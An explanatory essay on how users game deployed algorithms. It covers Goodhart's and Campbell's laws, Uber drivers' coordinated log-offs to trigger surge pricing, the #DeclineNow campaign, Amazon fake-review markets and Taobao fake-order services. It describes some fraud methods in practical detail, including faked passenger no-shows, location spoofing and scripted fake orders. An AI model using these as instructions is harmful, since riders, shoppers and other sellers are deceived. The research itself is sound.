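# How User Populations Learn to Game Deployed Algorithms, and What That Predicts for AI

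## What it means to game an algorithm

Gaming an algorithm means changing its input data to get a better decision without changing the quality the decision should depend on. It happens wherever software sorts people for money or attention, such as when ride-hailing apps set fares, online marketplaces rank shops, lenders score borrowers and search engines order web pages. In all four cases, the people affected have worked out part of what affects the result and taught one another. An algorithm's operator is the company or public body that runs it and can change it.

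Pupils, factory managers and loan applicants gamed human judges and paper rules before computers were involved, and many of the useful ideas about gaming come from economics, education and law. Software makes gaming easier to systematise. The law professors Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) point out in *The Algorithm Game* that a machine applies the same model to everybody, while human assessors differ from each other and from one day to the next.

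### Why a proxy weakens

Bambauer and Zarsky argue that there are only two ways to allocate something scarce. One is to pool the candidates and use a lottery or a queue, as the US diversity visa programme does. The other is to separate them by some quality such as skill, need or risk, which nobody can observe directly. A lender, for example, cannot observe whether someone will repay next year. Even in drunk-driving cases, courts rely on a reading of alcohol in breath or blood, which is close to impairment but is not the same thing. The operator therefore uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the hidden quality, chosen because the two have been correlated in the past.

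That past record comes mostly from people who had no reason to tamper with it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. Suppose a school starts admitting pupils by counting the books in their homes. Before the rule, a full shelf mostly meant that a household read. As more parents catch on and buy "an attic full of unread books", the count becomes worse at distinguishing households that read from those that only want a place.

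Some proxies are harder to game. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that people can game decision algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even when operators disclose a good deal. Much depends on how closely the proxy is linked to the ideal criterion and how easily people can alter the proxy. Books are only loosely linked to the criterion and are easy to alter. A work history or a home address is much harder to change.

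### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Three ideas from the 1970s describe this weakening, and writers often run them together.

By his own account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart first stated the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had each picked the measure of the money supply with the steadiest relationship to national income and made it a target. These relationships then broke down, most dramatically for the measures the banks had picked. The law says that a statistical pattern that has held so far "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

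The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in the mid-1970s about how governments evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. A police force that is judged by the share of crimes it solves may stop recording some complaints.

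The third is the Lucas critique. Lucas criticized the statistical models that economists used to compare policies in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People take the current policy into account when they decide what to do, so equations fitted under an old policy can stop holding under a new one. His main example was the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which he argued would shift once a government tried to exploit it.

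Goodhart's law is an observation about a correlation, and Goodhart says that no deep analysis lay behind it. Lucas supplies a mechanism that doesn't require anyone to deceive. A household that keeps spending through a tax surcharge because it knows the surcharge is temporary is behaving sensibly, but it still makes the forecast wrong. Campbell adds that the policing gets worse along with the accuracy of the crime figures. Goodhart also says that authorities that have set a target want to show success and may ignore manipulation when they notice it, which applies rather well to companies.

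Computer scientists tend to be less strict about the distinction between Campbell's and Goodhart's laws. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) treats them as two names for one phenomenon. By contrast, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies several distinct failures under Goodhart's name alone.

### Gaming and improvement

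Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as a deliberate change in behaviour that alters an algorithm's estimate without changing the characteristic being estimated. Their example is a health score based on food purchases and data from a Fitbit, a wearable step counter. Someone who buys carrots, leaves them uneaten and straps the Fitbit to the dog is gaming the score, because it rises while their health stays the same. Exercising and eating well also raises the score, but this is improvement, because the person becomes healthier and deserves the better decision.

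Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn this into a question about cause and effect. Take a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants find out and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule has produced improvement. If causation runs only the other way, with skilled people happening to contribute more, then the extra contributions raise the score and leave the skill where it was. In symbols, for a decision rule f and a true quality Y,

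I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where E is the average over the population. When I(f) is above zero the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

So the same act can be gaming in one setting and improvement in another, and neither the applicant's motives nor the choice of proxy determines which it is. Even if making contributions doesn't improve skill, the easiest way for applicants to make more of them may be to become better engineers first. In that case, a rule based only on contributions still does some good.

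Applying the definition takes causal knowledge that operators often lack. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as discovering the causal structure. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) criticizes the usual ways of sorting features into improvable and merely gameable ones on similar grounds. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) offers a more hopeful approach, in which the operator starts without knowing which features affect the outcome and learns this from people's responses.

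### Fraud, self-selection and attacks on software

Hardt and colleagues limit gaming to methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules". Bambauer and Zarsky also include false inputs, such as a misreported income. The narrower definition would exclude fake reviews, which are a clear case of gaming a ranking, so it works better to treat fraud as a separate question. Fraud depends on whether somebody told a lie that others relied on, and gaming on whether the input changed without a change in the quality it was supposed to measure. A fake review is both. The attic of unread books is gaming but not fraud, because nobody lied.

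Self-selection means joining or leaving because of the rule. Bambauer and Zarsky count avoidance as a type of gaming, with the smuggler who takes a road without checkpoints as an example. It is still worth keeping separate, because a job seeker who skips every employer that uses an automated test changes the pool of applicants without altering anyone's data. The test may work as well as ever on those who remain.

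A technical attack interferes with the software or its records, as when an intruder breaks into a lender's database and changes a score. Someone gaming the lender submits the ordinary inputs and lets the software run as written. The distinction is less clear when the software has bugs. *Gaming the System*, a paper about students and computer tutors, counts exploiting programming bugs as gaming.

### Four hard cases

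A student who studies for an exam usually raises their score by learning the material. Bambauer and Zarsky nevertheless class crash courses for the SAT, the American college admission test, as gaming, because they see no hope that such courses make anyone readier for college. Both judgements can be right, because "studying" includes learning algebra and also learning how to eliminate wrong answers. In an extreme case, a school experiment in Texarkana around 1970, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. There is some evidence that students who game learn less. *Gaming the System* cites a study in which students who often gamed a computer tutor, for instance by asking for hints until the answer appeared, learned 38% less than students who never did. Students who game also tend to start out weaker, so the gaming may not be the whole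 cause.

A borrower pays down a credit card the day before the card company reports the balance, and so looks less indebted. If the spending resumes the next morning, the risk of default hasn't changed. This is gaming, even though the borrower hasn't lied. But Bambauer and Zarsky acknowledge that gaming can occasionally make an estimate more accurate by correcting an existing error, and this could be such a case. Someone who puts everything on a card and pays it off every month was never much of a risk, and the early payment keeps a misleading balance out of the report. Milli and colleagues note that creditworthy people routinely do artificial things to raise their scores, such as opening a certain number of credit lines within a certain time.

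The driver who logs off to raise the fare is the hardest of the four cases to classify, because whether a driver is available can depend on the fare. Surge pricing raises fares automatically when riders outnumber the available drivers in an area. A driver who switches off the app and waits nearby lowers the count of available drivers without changing the number of people ready to drive, which is gaming by the definition. (A driver who goes home because the pay is poor has self-selected, and the lower count is correct.) But if "ready to drive" means ready to drive at the ordinary fare, a driver who refuses that fare isn't ready, and the lower count is accurate in that case too.

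A shop that asks only happy customers for reviews can raise its average rating without getting any better. This is gaming even if every review is honest, because the choice of who to ask distorts the rating. Fixing what annoyed the unhappy customers would have improved the shop itself.

### Who gets to call it gaming

Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" as a neutral term for conduct that runs "from parasitic, to benign, to downright noble". Most people hear it as an accusation, and much of the disagreement is over who may make that accusation. Miller and colleagues concede that the labels often carry a moral judgement, usually from the operator's side. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, describe gaming as an attempt to get a better outcome than the system's designers intended. This description defines gaming by the designers' intentions, and Sax and Wang question treating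 it only as a threat. In Rutgers' *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices*, an account of research on social media companies, the researchers object to what they call "platform paternalism", in which platforms pose as neutral arbiters while making decisions that suit their business.

In web search, the line between gaming and acceptable optimisation can be unclear for people trying to raise a site's ranking. Google's punishment of the retailer J.C. Penney in 2011, after irrelevant pages had linked to its site to push it up the results, seems a clear case. But British consultants who help websites rank higher regularly face less clear ones, according to fieldwork by Malte Ziewitz that Kozlowska (2021) summarises in *Rethinking Gaming*. Kozlowska asks whether trading links might be acceptable where paying for them is not, and whether a struggling small firm deserves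 more leeway than a big one.

Some gaming can be seen as legitimate bargaining. A driver whose fare is set by a formula can't negotiate with a person but can still withhold work, which seems no worse than negotiating. *Gaming the System* similarly treats much gaming as a defensive reaction by people who feel that a system has taken control away from them. The argument is strongest when the operator both sets the terms and bears the loss, and weaker when someone else relies on the score. A shopper misled by a rating had no part in any bargain, and Bambauer and Zarsky expect less accurate credit scoring to tighten credit overall, which would hurt other borrowers. Even the driver's bargaining affects others, because riders pay the higher fare.

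Preventing gaming also harms people. Milli and colleagues prove, under fairly broad assumptions about how hard it is for people to change, that when an operator gains accuracy by guarding against gaming, deserving people must do more to get the decision they deserve. The opportunity to game is also unequal. Bambauer and Zarsky expect wealthier and better-educated people to be better at gaming in general, and expect their gaming to be called shrewd when the same behavior by poorer people would be called cheating.

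### One person, many copies, or everyone at once

If only one man straps his Fitbit to his dog, his insurer gets one estimate wrong, but step counts remain as informative as before about everyone else.

If a policyholder can teach others his trick for inflating step counts, it is an exploit, a repeatable way of gaming a particular algorithm. A thousand policyholders might copy him. Each would still benefit without help from the others, but step counts would become a less reliable measure of health in general, which gives somebody a reason to act. According to Bambauer and Zarsky, makers of wearables refined their step counters in response to such cheating. Copying can also cancel the gain, as when every shop in a ranking gives itself the same boost and the order stays the same.

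Some actions, by contrast, do nothing unless many people take part. In 2016 more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest in North Dakota, amid rumours that police were using check-ins to identify protesters. The number of false check-ins made the signal too error-prone to use. Such actions take little know-how, but getting people to act together is difficult. Some may also be tempted to sit out. When drivers log off together to raise fares, a driver who stays online collects the higher fare without the wait.

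Ride-hailing illustrates this last kind of action, because drivers who withhold work must keep doing so together until the fare rises. Online marketplaces show what happens when copied exploits become a business, including fake reviews and fake orders that are clearly fraudulent. Credit scoring shows how much individuals can change their scores with truthful data, and whether those changes make lenders worse at predicting who will repay. Search operators and the people who write for their rankings have long responded to each other's changes, so search is a good case for examining whether countermeasures end gaming or only change its form.

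## Ride-hailing and delivery drivers who withhold work together

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft set fares partly by counting the drivers who are online. One driver who switches off the app near a busy airport has very little effect on the fare, but if a hundred do it together, the fare can jump within minutes, and they can then come back online to earn the higher fare. Food couriers similarly refuse a badly paid order until the platform offers more for it.

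### From a count of drivers to a fare

When a rider accepts a quoted price, the platform offers the trip to a nearby driver who is online and free. If that driver declines, the request passes to somebody else. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, split Uber's price into two parts:

fare = base cost + surge fee.

The base cost is a fixed charge plus an amount for each minute and mile, like a taxi fare. The surge fee depends on how many people want rides and how many drivers are available. In theory, it leads some riders to wait, draws drivers to areas that are short of them, and disappears once supply matches demand.

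Uber keeps some details of its formula private, so Schröder and colleagues simulated a simple one. Riders make two requests a minute, and outside rush hour a driver needs about half an hour to complete a trip and return. The surge fee is zero when at least 60 drivers are waiting, and it rises in a straight line to its maximum as that number falls to zero. If the maximum is $20, the fee is $5 with 45 drivers waiting. If 30 of them switch off their apps, the formula counts only 15 and the fee rises to $15, although all 45 are still in the same car park.

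Traffic can cause a surge without anybody planning it. During rush hour each trip takes longer, so fewer drivers are free and the surge fee goes up. The base cost also goes up, because riders pay by the minute. If a surge occurs while the roads are clear and the base cost is flat, it has another cause, such as a jump in ride requests or drivers turning off their apps together.

### Switching off until the surge

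In 2017 three researchers, Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson, reported that Uber drivers were arranging online to log off together. They had interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from the UberPeople forum, according to Warwick Business School, where two of them worked. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one driver wrote. When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that Uber already knew because it happened every week, and promised a "deactivation en masse" soon, apparently meaning another group log-off.

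*Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) lists gaming the system alongside guessing how it works, resisting it and switching to rival apps. Drivers repeated one another's stories on the forum, which created "an urge to act", according to the researchers, quoted in *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (Solman, 2017). Posts like these are good evidence that drivers tried to organise, but much weaker evidence that enough of them stayed offline to change the fare.

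In May 2019, WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a local television report, described a car park at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, that filled with 120 to 150 drivers, sometimes for hours. Several times a night they switched off their apps together for a minute or two, waited for the fare to climb, and came back online to lock it in. The drivers knew when the planes landed. *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted* (Youn and Theodorou, 2019) quotes one of them as saying that everybody switched off five minutes beforehand and that the surge reached "$10, $12, sometimes $19". Drivers told the station that their pay no longer covered their expenses and that Uber was taking 35 to 40 percent.

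Uber told ABC News that the behaviour was "neither widespread or permissible" and that it had technical safeguards against it. Lyft called it a possible violation of its guidelines and threatened to deactivate the accounts of drivers who took part. Drivers elsewhere disagreed with Uber about the scale, claiming in Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club* that it was happening across the country. Zalmanson told Youn and Theodorou that drivers do try, but that under Uber's strict surveillance "there's not a lot they can do".

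Price records are the best independent check. Schröder and colleagues collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas between 31 May and 25 June 2019. On evenings at Reagan National, the base cost was steady while the surge fee repeatedly jumped and fell back. The jumps had no apparent relationship to the number of seats on arriving planes, which they used as a rough measure of demand. They found similar patterns in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai.

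This supports the drivers' account at Reagan National, where there were also witnesses. The evidence for the other cities is weaker, because nobody in the study observed drivers going offline there, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that some of those surges may have had ordinary causes. Still, a practice that left similar traces on three continents would be unlikely to be limited to drivers at one airport.

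### The temptation to stay online

A driver's temptation to free-ride, by staying online while others switch off, depends on the surge fee and the number of riders. Schröder and colleagues show this with a game between two drivers. The payoffs in the table below are for an average of 1.2 riders between the two drivers, a base fare of $20 and a maximum surge fee of $12. These dollar amounts are illustrative, but the payoff rules come from their model.

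| One driver's expected earnings | Other driver stays online | Other driver switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Stays online | $12.00 | $22.00 |
| Switches off | $4.40 | $19.20 |

If both drivers stay online, they share 1.2 riders at $20, so each expects $12. If one switches off, the fare rises to $22. The driver who stayed online is certain of a rider at that price, while the other returns to whatever demand is left. If both switch off, the fare reaches $32 and they share the riders when they return. The model assumes the drivers can return and accept a trip before the price adjusts.

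The two drivers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by staying online, whatever the other does, so both stay online and earn $12 each. They could have earned $19.20 each if both had switched off.

Changing the numbers can remove the dilemma. With a maximum surge fee of $24, two drivers who both switch off expect $26.40 each, while one who stays online when the other switches off gets only $24. If each trusts the other to switch off, neither has a reason to stay online, though a driver who switches off alone still does badly. With 1.8 riders for the two drivers and the original $12 maximum, switching off is the better choice even if the other driver stays online. That may be why the Reagan National drivers chose the minutes before a landing. They were also waiting in one place, which presumably made it easier to agree on a time and notice who ignored it.

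Switching off is riskier for drivers when riders give up as the price rises. Schröder and colleagues therefore suggest shared rides, which need fewer drivers, and better public transport, which gives riders an alternative. They are sceptical of capping the surge fee, as Uber did at Reagan National after the reports. If riders are sensitive to price, a cap can make switching off safer, because it keeps the surge too small to drive them away. A cap does help in the table's example, where cutting the maximum from $24 to $12 gives drivers a reason to stay online again, but that example assumes that riders will pay any price. Prices recorded at Reagan National after the cap still show surges, all reaching the same height.

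The researchers also simulated 160 drivers at one location and reproduced the evening pattern of short, repeated surges. The simulation is limited evidence about whether cooperation would last, because the simulated drivers follow a strategy that maximises their joint profit. This largely builds in the cooperation that real drivers have to maintain.

### Declining cheap orders

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two drivers for the American food delivery company DoorDash, started the #DeclineNow campaign in 2019. DoorDash pays by the delivery, and its drivers cover their own fuel and repairs. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) cites an estimate that nearly a third of orders lost money for the driver after basic expenses. Levy and Kanelopoulos believed that when one driver declined an order, DoorDash offered it to another for slightly more, perhaps an extra 25 cents. They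 asked drivers to decline anything below $7. As with switching off, declining a $4 order is gaming only if the driver would otherwise have taken it.

Sigg and colleagues modeled the campaign with numbers based on public reports and drivers' accounts. In the model, one order arrives each minute, initially paying $4. The platform offers it to a random available driver and raises the pay by 25 cents after each refusal. Campaigners refuse until the pay reaches $7, and other drivers accept any offer. A delivery takes 30 minutes and costs the driver $3.60, so the driver keeps 40 cents from a $4 order and $3.40 from a $7 order.

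In the model, 30 drivers or fewer all have enough work. Each makes two deliveries an hour, earning 80 cents after costs if they accept every order and $6.80 if they hold out for higher pay. Drivers outside the campaign get no benefit from it, so joining is clearly the better choice. This result comes partly from a generous assumption that the platform can offer an order again to the driver who just refused it, which lets a lone driver bid up their own pay. The campaign's own theory was that refusing an order raised the pay only for the next driver.

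With more than 30 drivers, they have to compete. It takes 12 refusals to raise an order from $4 to $7, and a campaigner must then receive the thirteenth offer. If q is the share of free drivers who belong to the campaign, the chance of this is

q¹³.

Campaigners get about a quarter of the orders when they make up 90% of the free drivers, but only roughly one in 8,000 when they make up 50%. Their chances are a little better than these figures suggest, because drivers who accept low-paying orders are then busy for half an hour, so campaigners make up a larger share of the drivers still free.

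Sigg and colleagues prove that the average driver always gains in this model, however small the campaign. But the gain often goes to drivers who aren't campaigning. Campaigners wait unpaid while the offer for an order rises, and a non-campaigner can take it at $5 or $6. Campaigners earn more than the others only if they are a large share of the workforce and there aren't too many surplus drivers. Real surpluses can be very large. In one large Asian city that Sigg and colleagues cite, 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers were available for fewer than 75 jobs.

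The theorem also depends on the platform raising its offer until somebody accepts, and on customers continuing to order in the meantime. A real platform could stop raising its offer. Sigg and colleagues note that even small groups can, by contrast, have considerable power against a system that learns from users' data.

They suggest that campaigners work in shifts. Suppose 100 drivers compete for work that would occupy 30, and 80 of them have joined. If the 80 split into two shifts, only 60 drivers are on the road at any time, 40 campaigners and 20 others. But campaigners then make up two-thirds of the drivers on the road, down from four-fifths. In the simulations, shifts were still worthwhile for large groups, although they take much more organising than individual refusals. Campaigners need a smaller share of the workforce if the platform offers each order only to a few nearby drivers.

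In an experiment run by drivers, those who accepted every order made $12.41 an hour before expenses, while those who declined low-paying ones made $21.15. Sigg and colleagues take this as evidence that the strategy works. It suggests that being selective pays, but a driver who skips bad orders and waits for good ones could earn more even if no order's pay rose. To show that the campaign raised pay, someone would have to track how the pay for the same orders changed as drivers refused them.

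### Tricks one driver can manage alone

Drivers can use many of their methods without agreement from other drivers, so those methods don't face a free-rider problem. *Hands on the Wheel* was an early study of these methods. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* is broader, drawing on about 980,000 posts from UberPeople between 2015 and 2021 and 22 interviews with American drivers.

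One dishonest trick exploits the fee that passengers pay for failing to turn up. A forum member described going to the pickup point, switching off location sharing, and moving to where the passenger was really standing. The driver then watched from a safe distance and cancelled after five minutes as a "no-show".

Drivers could also get around the daily limit on Uber's destination filter, which lets them ask for trips in the direction they want to go. Uber allowed two uses a day but counted a use only if the driver reached the destination with the filter on. Drivers who turned it off a few minutes before arriving could use it as often as they liked.

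Some drivers falsify their location. One forum member described an app for a modified iPhone that would report the longest route to Uber while the driver took the shortest. The member was threatening to release the app nationwide if Uber extended a surge scheme from Charlotte to the rest of the country, so the post isn't evidence that many drivers used it. Couriers for Amazon's Flex delivery service hung phones in trees and synchronised them with their own, which gave them an advantage in getting location-based offers.

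In China, delivery workers cooperated with restaurants to place fictitious orders that counted towards bonuses. Sigg and colleagues list this as collective action, but one driver and one restaurant could presumably do it by themselves, and they are much easier to organise than a car park full of drivers.

Refusing unwanted trips is the simplest method and probably the most common. Drivers who disliked UberPOOL, which put several passengers in one car, either ignored its requests or took the first passenger and then logged off. One wrote on the UberPeople forum that the requests stopped after he or she had ignored them for two or three days. Uber may have intended this as a penalty, but the driver was delighted. Other drivers may have been less happy, because rejected trips tend to go to them.

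### Flat surges and individual offers

Uber's best-documented redesign targeted this kind of trip selection. Surge pay used to be multiplicative, so if the map in the driver's app showed "1.6x", every fare from that area rose by 60%. By 2019 Uber was moving to additive surge, in which "$7.80" on the map meant an extra $7.80 for every trip, with an adjustment for very long ones. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) gives the theory behind the change. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and a university.

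Pay is incentive compatible here if a driver earns the most by accepting every trip. A surge multiplier fails this test when surges are short. Suppose a driver normally earns 50 cents a minute, and a surge that multiplies pay by 1.6 is about to end. The driver can take a 10-minute trip for $8 or hold out for a 40-minute trip that pays $32. Even if the driver finishes the short trip and immediately gets 30 minutes of ordinary work for $15, the total is only $23, so the driver has a reason to refuse the short trip.

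With a flat $7.80 added instead, the short trip pays $12.80 and the long one $27.80. A driver who takes the short trip and does the same $15 of ordinary work also earns $27.80, so the driver no longer has that reason to refuse it. The two trips together cost almost the same under either scheme, at $40 with the multiplier and $40.60 with the flat amount.

Real surges are less tidy, and Garg and Nazerzadeh show that the ideal payment for a trip of length τ has the form

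w(τ) = mτ + z·q(τ),

where m is a rate per minute, q(τ) is the probability that conditions will have switched between surge and normal by the end of the trip, and z sets how much that matters. During a surge q(τ) levels off as trips get longer, so a flat addition is a good approximation. If a surge lasts all day, a multiplier may work better.

They tested the idea on 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a nonprofit service in Texas that used surge multipliers. For each trip, they found another driver who was free nearby and compared what the two earned over the next 90 minutes. Higher surges made long trips more valuable but did little for short ones. When the researchers recalculated pay using flat additions with the same total cost, short trips at high surge became worth about $15 an hour more. The recalculation assumes that drivers would have behaved as before, so it doesn't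 show how they would respond to the better incentive.

Additive surge does not seem to prevent switch-offs, because the extra payment still depends on how many drivers are visible. The Reagan National drivers described their surges in dollars, so they may already have been on the additive scheme. A flat amount could even make it easier to agree on a switch-off, since every driver in the car park gains about the same however far their next passenger is going.

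A more direct defence is to hide the information that drivers use to coordinate. A driver who worked for Uber from 2015 to 2021 recalled in *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* that surge tricks worked only "until the algorithm adjusts". After that, drivers who waited offline found that the surge didn't appear, or that they couldn't sign on. The driver believed that Uber had stopped showing real-time information because of these tricks. This is one person's interpretation, but it fits Uber's claim to have safeguards.

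Upfront offers also change what drivers know before they accept a trip. Drivers often used to learn a passenger's destination only at the pickup, so some phoned ahead to ask or cancelled on arrival if they disliked the destination. From January 2020, Uber showed drivers in California the destination and an estimate of their pay before they accepted, so they could decline a trip at the start instead of cancelling it later. Garg and Nazerzadeh regard incentive-compatible pay as an important step towards showing drivers this information, because without such pay drivers would use the information to pick out the best trips.

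Upfront offers may also weaken switch-offs, if the platform sets each offer separately and drivers no longer have a shared surge price to watch. Some recent evidence suggests that platforms do set prices individually. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a report in which Len Sherman of Columbia Business School analysed millions of trip requests and tens of thousands of driver pay and trip records. He accused Uber of "algorithmic price discrimination on both sides of its marketplace", by selectively raising fares and cutting drivers' pay. Uber disputed the findings and called its pricing transparent and fair. On the riders' side, *Monopoly Busters Caucus Co-Chairs Press Uber and Lyft* (Office of Rep. Chris Deluzio, 2026) cites a Consumer Reports investigation which found that both companies routinely quoted customers significantly different prices for the same route at about the same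 time.

There is much less evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how drivers have adapted than on prices. Drivers can still decline offers, at least until robotaxis replace them. Declining works on individual offers when the platform raises the ones drivers refuse, as some platforms apparently do. In 2023 James Farrar, who campaigns for gig workers, reported that refusing a job from the British delivery company Deliveroo for 90 minutes had raised the offer from £6.04 to £9.20. When Sigg and colleagues asked a #DeclineNow group whether the method worked elsewhere, the answers suggested that all the apps add money to orders nobody takes. But one member said the companies keep bringing in new drivers who don't know any better and accept the low offers.

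## Fake reviews, fake orders and inflated ratings in online marketplaces

A seller in an online marketplace can buy a higher place in the search results without other sellers' help, whereas a ride-hailing driver who wants a higher fare usually needs other drivers to go offline too. On Amazon, a five-star review has typically cost the seller a little less than the price of the product. On Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace for small sellers, a fake order cost about 70 cents to a dollar in 2014.

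### Rank brings sales, and sales bring rank

Marketplaces keep their ranking formulas secret, but sellers know the main inputs. Amazon calculates a product's Best Seller Rank from its recent sales, and its search results seem to favour products with higher ratings and more reviews. Taobao gave a shop one reputation point for each completed sale with a good rating. Sales, reviews and ratings are proxies for whether the next customer will be satisfied.

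They also reinforce each other. More people see a product near the top of the results, so it sells more and collects more reviews, which help to keep it there. Suppose each extra sale leads, through a better position, to r further sales. If a seller fakes n sales, the total is

n + nr + nr² + … = n / (1 − r),

provided r is below 1. With r at 0.5, ten fake sales turn into twenty sales in all, and then the effect dies out. With r at 1 or above, the push would sustain itself and the seller would only have to cheat once. Real rankings are messier, because rivals are pushing too, but a good test is whether sales hold up after the seller stops paying.

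### Buying five-star reviews on Amazon

The best evidence comes from *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), because the researchers directly observed sellers buying reviews instead of guessing from a review's wording whether it was fake. Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020, the researchers counted about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews in each. The assistants picked posts roughly at random, found the products on Amazon, and noted when each seller started and stopped recruiting, which gave the researchers about 1,500 products to follow.

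A deal began with a photo of the product and a private message. The seller told the reviewer which words to search for, because a link might have alerted Amazon. The reviewer bought the product, waited (sellers usually asked for ten days), posted a five-star review, preferably with photos, and got a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller added a commission, which averaged $6.24. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) reports that three-quarters of the paid reviewers it covers started through targeted advertisements on Facebook. One recalled that every third or fourth post offered free products.

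The seller gets the sale price back from Amazon, minus a fee, so the main cost of a fake review is making the product. He et al. compare two products that both sell for $25. The table uses their formula, with a 6.56% sales tax, a 2.9% PayPal fee, an 8% Amazon fee and no commission for the reviewer.

| | Product that costs $15 to make | Product that costs $20 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
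| Profit on each extra genuine sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Genuine sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

At the same price, a product that is cheaper to make, and probably worse, needs far fewer extra sales to pay for a fake review. Cost may also explain why sellers rarely use fake reviews to attack competitors. They would have to pay the full price of a rival's product, and any customers the rival lost might go to another seller. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), which draws on the same kind of Facebook groups, reports that sellers there bought only positive reviews.

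Once recruiting began, the average rating of new reviews rose from about 4.3 stars to 4.5, and the number of reviews per week roughly doubled. Sales rose from around 16 units a week to 20, including purchases by the paid reviewers. Products also moved up the search results, and their position number fell by about a third.

Ratings dropped back within two to four weeks. After recruiting stopped, sales fell too, and ratings ended up lower than before the campaign. The better search position lasted at least two months, so part of the loop continued. But customers who found the products there bought less, which He and colleagues attribute to the lower ratings and a rise in one-star reviews. In the formula above, r was below 1 for these products.

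Sellers often cut their prices and bought more advertising while they were recruiting, and either could have raised sales. To separate the effects, He and colleagues used a period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted reviews in unusually large numbers. They identified 74 products whose sellers had the bad luck to start recruiting around then, and compared them with about 1,300 whose sellers recruited at other times. Relative to the unlucky products, the others ended up with a sales-rank number about 31% lower, and a lower number means more sales. (The paper gives the gap as 45.5%, which is how much higher the unlucky products' number was.)

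The effect disappeared when they pretended the mass deletion had happened four weeks earlier or later, which is reassuring. But the comparison group had only 74 products, and American shopping was unusual in mid-March 2020, so I trust the direction of this result more than its size.

### Whether good products buy reviews too

Fake reviews might do little harm if the sellers who bought them mostly had good products. A good new product has a cold-start problem because nobody buys it, and so nobody reviews it, until it has reviews. Its seller also has more to gain from fake reviews than the seller of a bad product, since satisfied customers will go on to leave genuine praise. In a 2006 model by Chrysanthos Dellarocas, cited by He and colleagues, mainly the better sellers manipulate ratings, which makes the ratings more informative. This happens if demand rises faster and faster as the rating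 goes up, which is plausible where the top few search results get most of the attention.

Some of the data fit this view. The products averaged 4.4 stars when their sellers were first seen recruiting, compared with 4.2 for competing products, so they weren't obviously failing, although earlier campaigns may have inflated their average. But few were new, with only 94 of the 1,500 in their first month on Amazon.

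The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70% after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. That is harder to reconcile with the products being good, since genuine customers should then have kept the ratings up. The youngest products, which have the strongest justification for buying reviews, did worst. Among those listed for under 60 days, more than a fifth of ratings were one-star two months later. One-star reviews from before the campaigns tended to mention peculiarities of the product, while later ones used words such as "broke", "stop work" and "waste money".

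Buyers can also leave one-star reviews to protest an inflated rating, so some of these products may have been mediocre rather than bad, though their buyers would still have been misled. The results are also averages, so some good sellers may buy reviews too, perhaps because their rivals do. Well-known brands were almost absent from the Facebook groups but could have used more private channels. Still, the evidence is fairly strong that, for the sellers in these groups, fake reviews mostly helped worse products.

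### Fake orders on Taobao

Unlike a fake review, a fake order creates a whole transaction, though usually nothing is shipped. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, monitored five websites that sold this service to Taobao shops. In two months of 2014 they recorded 219,165 fake orders requested by more than 11,000 sellers, for goods priced at about $3.5 million in total.

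The seller deposits the price of the goods and a commission with the website and posts a task. A worker takes it, often within minutes, and follows a script that imitates shopping. The worker might search for the product by keyword, look at three other shops first, spend five minutes on the page, and ask the seller a few questions in Taobao's chat. On all five sites, more than 73% of tasks required at least one such step. The worker then pays, and the seller enters a parcel tracking number bought from the website. A few days later the worker confirms that the nonexistent parcel has arrived, leaves a perfect rating, and gets the money back plus 80% of the commission, while the website keeps the rest.

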